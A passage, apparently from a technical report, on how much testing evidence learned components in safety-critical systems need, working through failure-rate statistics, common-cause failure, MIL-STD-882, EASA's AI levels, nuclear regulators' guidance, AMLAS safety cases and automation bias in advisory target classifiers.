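*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p*

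Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Any failure raises the number:

| Failures observed | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

At ten flight trials a day, 3,000 trials would take ten months and 30,000 would take more than eight years. In 2003, Patriot had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Showing an error rate below one in a million would take three million trials.

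Small samples support much weaker conclusions. In the water-plant study, the plant stayed within its safe limits in all 50 runs, which the team correctly reports as an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. A competing system without the learned model had five violations, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

The same arithmetic applies to deadlines. If 5,000 timed runs include no late output, the rate of late outputs is probably below one in 1,700. A component that runs ten times a second could still be late about once every three minutes.

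The trials also have to be independent. If ten flights each provide 300 camera frames, and frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth only about 20 independent trials, or two per flight. Twenty successes only support a failure rate below 14%.

### When the evidence stops applying

Retraining produces a new component, and trials of the old one don't automatically count for it. A team that flies ten trials a day and retrains every month would get only about 300 trials of each version. It can run a new version on old recordings in an afternoon, but the more versions it tests this way, the more likely it is that a poor one will pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The final test therefore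 needs data that nobody used to choose between versions.

The mix of test scenarios can be just as misleading. Suppose a classifier never fails in easy cases but fails in 5% of hard ones. If only 1% of the trials are hard, its overall failure rate is one in 2,000, and it may well pass. If half the cases during an attack are hard, the rate rises to one in 40. Engineers should count easy and hard cases separately and collect enough trials of each.

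Equipment also changes after the tests. When Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues changed the model's settings to imitate a mismatch caused by a worn pump and a sticking valve, violations rose from none to five in 50 runs.

The calculation is unreliable against an opponent who adapts, because a failure rate describes situations that arise by chance. An opponent can look for the one situation in 10,000 that makes the component fail and then repeat it. A proof is then more valuable than any number of trials, because it covers every input in its region, including those an opponent would choose. Where a proof is impossible, testers have to search for failures as an opponent would. Such a search can be productive, as the 36 counterexamples for the road-sign classifiers show.

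Simulation can run many trials, including ones too dangerous to stage, and is good at exposing faults in a component's logic, but it cannot reveal problems that the simulator's designers left out. The water-plant study simulated its network switches in software, where installing a new rule took 6.4 ms on average. Measurements of six commercial switches, cited in the study, found that some confirm a rule well before applying it. The delay reached 400 ms on one switch and, in rare cases, 22 seconds on another. More simulated runs would not have revealed such delays. Testers therefore have to measure timing on the real hardware and run enough real trials to check that the simulator predicts what happens.

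### Copies that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two components to reduce the number of trials needed is valid only if the components fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 trials, both would then fail together once in a million. Two copies of the same network given the same image will make the same mistake, much as two operators reading the same display may. A second copy therefore helps if a chip breaks, but not if the network mislabels the image.

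Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. A simple model uses β for the share of failures that affect both components at once:

*chance that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²*

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail, if each fails once in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if only a tenth of failures have a common cause, the pair fails about 100 times as often as the product of the two components' failure rates would predict. Testing each component 3,000 times does not measure this fraction, β. Engineers would need about three million trials of the pair to support the one-in-a-million figure directly.

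Using different networks can reduce β. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes letting several diverse networks vote. If three networks each make mistakes 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. If a tenth of each network's mistakes are common to all three, the majority is wrong about once in 800 cases. Networks trained on the same recordings or fed by the same camera are likely to share some mistakes, even if their designs are very different.

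Voting also takes time. Three networks that each need 6 ms take 18 ms when they run one after another. If they run side by side on one graphics processor, the same overload can make all three late, so the processor becomes a common cause of failure.

Handwritten software has the same weakness. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and ports of Dhahran. Any other battery that had run the same software for 100 hours would have had the same clock error and searched for the Scud in the wrong place. Restarting the batteries one at a time every few hours would have kept the errors small and the others running.

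## How safety standards match evidence to authority and consequence

Safety standards set the amount of evidence required according to how much harm a failure could do and how directly the component controls the hazard. Three thousand trials would be excessive for a component that sorts recordings after an engagement, but far too few for one that fires missiles by itself.

Control matters because it determines who can catch a mistake. An officer who compares a classifier's label with other evidence may notice that it is wrong. If the weapon fires automatically on that label, only the people who built and tested the classifier could have prevented the error. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), one of the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems is that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester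 when a machine acts without human control.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for system safety. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version of 27 September 2023 as current. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) connects Change 1 with the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm and reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, was then only a possibility, and the Pentagon appears not to have published one since. The categories below come from the original text of 882E, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012).

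For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability. Maintenance records show how often a valve sticks, but the standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. It therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has.

Severity has four classes. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A marginal one could cost someone a day's work, and anything smaller is negligible. Control has five categories, and the two scales together give a criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5:

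| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts by itself, and nothing can reliably step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts by itself, but an independent safeguard has time to step in; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
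| 4. Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigour", which is the work engineers must do. Index 5 requires no further work, and index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth testing and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

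### One classifier, two grades

Suppose the ship's learned classifier is only advisory. It labels tracks, and officers with plenty of time compare its labels with friendly replies, flight plans and radio calls. A wrong label could still contribute to someone's death, so the severity is catastrophic. The control category is 4 and the index is 3.

If the label "hostile" instead launches an interceptor automatically, the severity stays the same, but the control category and the index are both 1. The engineers must then analyse the design and the code as well.

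These are the least informative tasks on the list for a neural network, because its code mostly multiplies and adds, while its behaviour comes from millions of fitted numbers. A code review might find that the software mixes up feet and metres, but it won't reveal that the network mistakes jets for missiles from certain angles. In-depth testing might reveal that, but both grades already require it, and the standard doesn't set a number of trials. A 2023 presentation to NDIA, the US defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning. A programme that moves its classifier from advising to triggering action therefore has to decide for itself what extra evidence to demand about the data and the trained network.

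Giving the crew a veto doesn't change the index for a catastrophic hazard. If they have time to use the veto, the control category is 2, but the index is still 1. This is sensible because many vetoes come too late.

For displays that need an immediate response, the standard's category 2 assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs. Taken literally, this means the operator can never respond early enough, so the drafters presumably meant the reverse.

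A programme can also skip the required work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then pays for the missing work or seeks formal acceptance of the high risk, with a user representative's agreement. The index therefore determines how openly a programme must accept missing evidence, but it does not prohibit any placement.

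### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades systems by the authority they have. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, distinguishes four levels. The network that finds runways in camera images, described earlier, could serve at any of them:

| Level | What the system does | The runway network as an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Logs runway positions for later study |
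| 1 | Assists a person | Highlights the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands the aircraft by itself |

The level describes authority, and the assurance effort also depends on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

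EASA calls its approach to the evidence "learning assurance". Engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, but they can't do this for a network's fitted numbers, so they must instead show that the training and test data are correct and representative, that they managed the training properly, and that the model works on data it wasn't trained on. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) quotes the agency as calling this last point the main challenge. The evidence applies only within a declared operational domain. If the runway network's domain is daylight with five kilometres of visibility, daytime testing doesn't support using it at night.

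The framework sets objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting them. The paper proposes some.

EASA may also give credit for accidents that a system prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the agency's latest concept paper, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though not for the most catastrophic failures. Such a rule would usually not help in missile defence, where failing to act can also kill, because both the benefit and the possible harm would be too large.

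SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 and are preparing a standard for developing learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but it is now the end of December (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). A companion document on reinforcement learning, the method behind some of the target selectors and radar schedulers described earlier, is due in June 2027.

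None of the European material was a finished rule in early December 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (levels 1 and 2) | Published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 (adds level 3) | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August; still a proposal |
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; still a proposal |
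| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft |

*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. That proposal was not among the publications EASA listed in September. A manufacturer can use these documents to plan its evidence but cannot yet rely on them to win approval.

### The nuclear regulators' preference for simple technology

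A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor when a measurement such as temperature or pressure crosses a fixed limit. It follows prescribed rules and needs no learned component. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) discusses where AI might be added.

The regulators sort uses into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Regions one and two cover failures with little or no effect on safety. In region three, a failure could be serious, but someone can verify the output before acting on it, as when AI helps to design a safety system. In region four, people may be unable to verify the output within a reasonable time, so either the AI must work properly or something more robust must limit the harm when it doesn't. The regulators' example is AI that optimises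 control and protection.

Time matters more here than in EASA's levels. The same recommendation can fall in region three if engineers have a week to check it, but in region four if operators have ten seconds.

The regulators also warn that AI can harm the reactor indirectly. For example, an AI system with no connection to the reactor might analyze turbine maintenance records and recommend skipping some of the work. If the turbine then shuts down more often, the reactor does too, and the protection system has to act more often, which gives it more chances to fail.

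The paper generally advises using the simplest suitable technology and, in many cases, pairing AI with that technology so that unknown failures do no harm. It says that for some uses the consequences of a failure may be so high that justifying AI at all would be "very challenging". It does not call for a ban, and its disclaimer says that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reports that an October 2024 review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI. That finding does not show that any particular use of AI meets the rules. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators and companies examined AI that detects anomalies in a running plant. For high-stakes decisions, participants wanted several layers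 of defence, such as rules or physics models that corroborate the AI's output. They considered an explanation from the AI insufficient by itself.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU* that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" learned models to work under independent checks. Their company sells such a system, and the claim is overstated because their own sources include a proposed rule, concept papers and an unfinished standard. The documents do agree, though, on moving towards such a requirement.

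### Building the case for a pedestrian recogniser

Grades set how much evidence a component needs, but not how that evidence should fit together. A safety case organizes the evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Each of its six stages produces one part of the argument.

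The first stage defines what the whole system must do and what it needs from the learned component. Suppose a car travelling at up to 20 m/s on dry roads has to stop for pedestrians. With the braking figures used earlier, it has to start reacting at least 36 metres away.

In the second stage, engineers turn this into testable requirements. The recogniser might have to detect at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians before the car is within 36 metres, place each within 5 metres of their true position, and return a result within 0.1 seconds of the image. The first requirement counts pedestrians instead of images because misses in successive images are not independent. Engineers also have to check whether the requirements are sufficient. A network that reported pedestrians everywhere in every image could meet all three, so the list also needs a limit on needless braking.

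The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images come from a camera similar to the one in use, mounted at a similar height. A complete set shows rain, dusk, people in wheelchairs and, after the crash in Tempe, people pushing bicycles across the road away from a crosswalk. Accurate labels put each person in the right place, and a balanced set has enough of the rarer cases. The team keeps separate data for training, its own tests and final verification.

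In the fourth stage, the team trains the model and records its reasons for each choice. A larger network might recognise more pedestrians but take 0.15 seconds, which would be too slow to use, however accurate it was.

The fifth stage is verification on data held back for that purpose. Suppose the recogniser detects all 9,600 pedestrians in daylight and misses 4 of 400 at night. The overall miss rate is 0.04%, within the limit of 0.1%. But the night miss rate is 1%, ten times the limit, so the safety case fails for night driving.

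The team could retrain the network and verify it again with fresh data, or change how the car uses the network. At 36 km/h (10 m/s), the same formula gives a reaction distance of about 14 metres. If the recogniser meets its requirements at that distance in the dark, limiting the car to that speed at night would make the existing network acceptable.

In the last stage, engineers test the component in the real car, with its actual camera, processor and brakes, and check that the assumptions behind the earlier stages still hold. A dirty windscreen or a slower processor could invalidate laboratory results. Engineers also record errors in use, since a new kind of electric scooter, for example, might not resemble anything in the training data.

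AMLAS makes gaps easier to find, because every claim needs evidence and every requirement has to come from a hazard. The figure of 999 in 1,000 has to come from the analysis of the whole car, including what else could prevent a collision, because AMLAS doesn't determine whether that figure is good enough.

### Giving the critical duty to a simpler part

Engineers can reduce the evidence a learned component needs by making something else responsible for preventing the accident. Suppose a learned controller runs a chemical process, and a simple temperature switch shuts it down at a fixed limit. An accident then requires both to fail:

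*allowed error rate of the controller = allowed accident rate ÷ chance that the switch fails when needed*

If the plant may have at most one accident in a million hours, and the switch fails once in 10,000 demands, the controller may push the temperature to the limit once every 100 hours. Without the switch, it could do so only once in a million hours, and no practical amount of testing could show that it met that requirement.

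The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows this kind of division. Engineers can split a requirement at the standard's highest integrity level, ASIL D, into two at the lower level B if the two are sufficiently independent. In MIL-STD-882, redundant independent safeguards can move software into control category 3, which changes the index for a catastrophic hazard from 1 to the less critical 2.

The division has a practical limit even when the parts are independent. One shutdown every 100 hours is almost 90 a year, which few operators would tolerate. It would also place the kind of repeated demand on the protection system that the nuclear regulators warn against.

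Independence is easy to lose. Suppose the controller and the switch share a temperature sensor, and a sensor fault causes 1% of the controller's errors. The switch then receives the same false reading and does nothing, so the accident rate rises to about one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit again, the controller could make an error only about once in 10,000 hours, rather than once in 100.

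A wiring diagram will show a shared sensor, but other dependencies are harder to see. Two teams may write separate programs from the same mistaken specification. One technician may miscalibrate both instruments. Someone may disable the simple part, as Uber did with the built-in emergency braking on its Volvo test car. To test a claim of independence, engineers can take each way the learned part could fail and ask what the simple part would measure at that moment, who set it up, and whether it would still be switched on.

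For hostile identification, there is usually no simple independent device, such as a temperature switch, that can perform the safety function. The nearest substitute is often the operator, who then counts as the independent safeguard. If the operator's only evidence is the classifier's label, the operator is not independent of the classifier.

### Advisory in name only

The main objection to grading by control is that a supplier can call its classifier "advisory" because an officer formally decides, even if officers always follow it. Under MIL-STD-882, that label can change the index from 1 to 3 without any change to the software. The label also makes missing evidence easier to accept, because a programme that skips the work for index 3 records only a medium risk, which doesn't need the formal agreement of the users' representative.

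A careful reading of the definitions closes part of this loophole. The table applies them to the ship's classifier, although EASA and the nuclear regulators do not regulate weapons:

| Placement | MIL-STD-882 control category | EASA level | Nuclear region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises officers who have other evidence and time to use it | 4 | 1 | Three |
| Advises officers who must act on the label immediately | 2 | 1 | Four |
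| Fires unless vetoed, with enough time for a veto | 2 | 2 | Four |
| Fires with no time for anyone to intervene | 1 | 3 | Four |

The standards disagree about the second row. MIL-STD-882 puts a display that demands an immediate response in the same category as a machine that acts under a veto, and the nuclear scheme moves it to region four because nobody can verify the label in time. EASA keeps it at level 1 but also makes assurance depend on reliance. It proposes that a software tool used by an aviation organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified if people rely on the output without that check. EASA also tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic, and states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

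MIL-STD-882 gives another reason to doubt that having an operator check the label is a sufficient safeguard, because such a check is a procedure. The standard ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness and puts procedures and training last, after warning devices. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it says programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

The better reply to the objection is to grade control by what happens in practice. Testers can plant wrong labels in realistic exercises and count how many lead to a wrong action. The earlier formula for errors that get past both machine and operator, rearranged, then gives the classifier's limit:

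*allowed error rate of the classifier = allowed rate of wrong actions ÷ share of its errors that people act on*

Suppose a navy will accept a wrong engagement for at most one in 10,000 harmless aircraft. If the classifier triggers engagements automatically, every error becomes a wrong engagement, so it may be wrong at most once in 10,000. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the classifier only advises operators, and they act on 10% of its errors, the limit is one in 1,000 and 3,000 such trials are enough. If automation bias raises that share to 60%, the limit tightens to about one in 6,000 and 18,000 trials are needed.

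Grading by practice is difficult because developers need a grade before anyone has used the system. The first grade has to rest on exercises, where crews who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Suppliers control the display, the time allowed and whether the label appears before the evidence, all of which affect how often crews follow the label, but they may still complain that they can't control how crews behave.

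A good advisory system also tends to receive a stricter safety grade over time, because crews come to rely on it. If the share of its errors that a crew acts on rises from 10% to 60% after a year of reliable service, the danger has grown sixfold, even though the software is the same.
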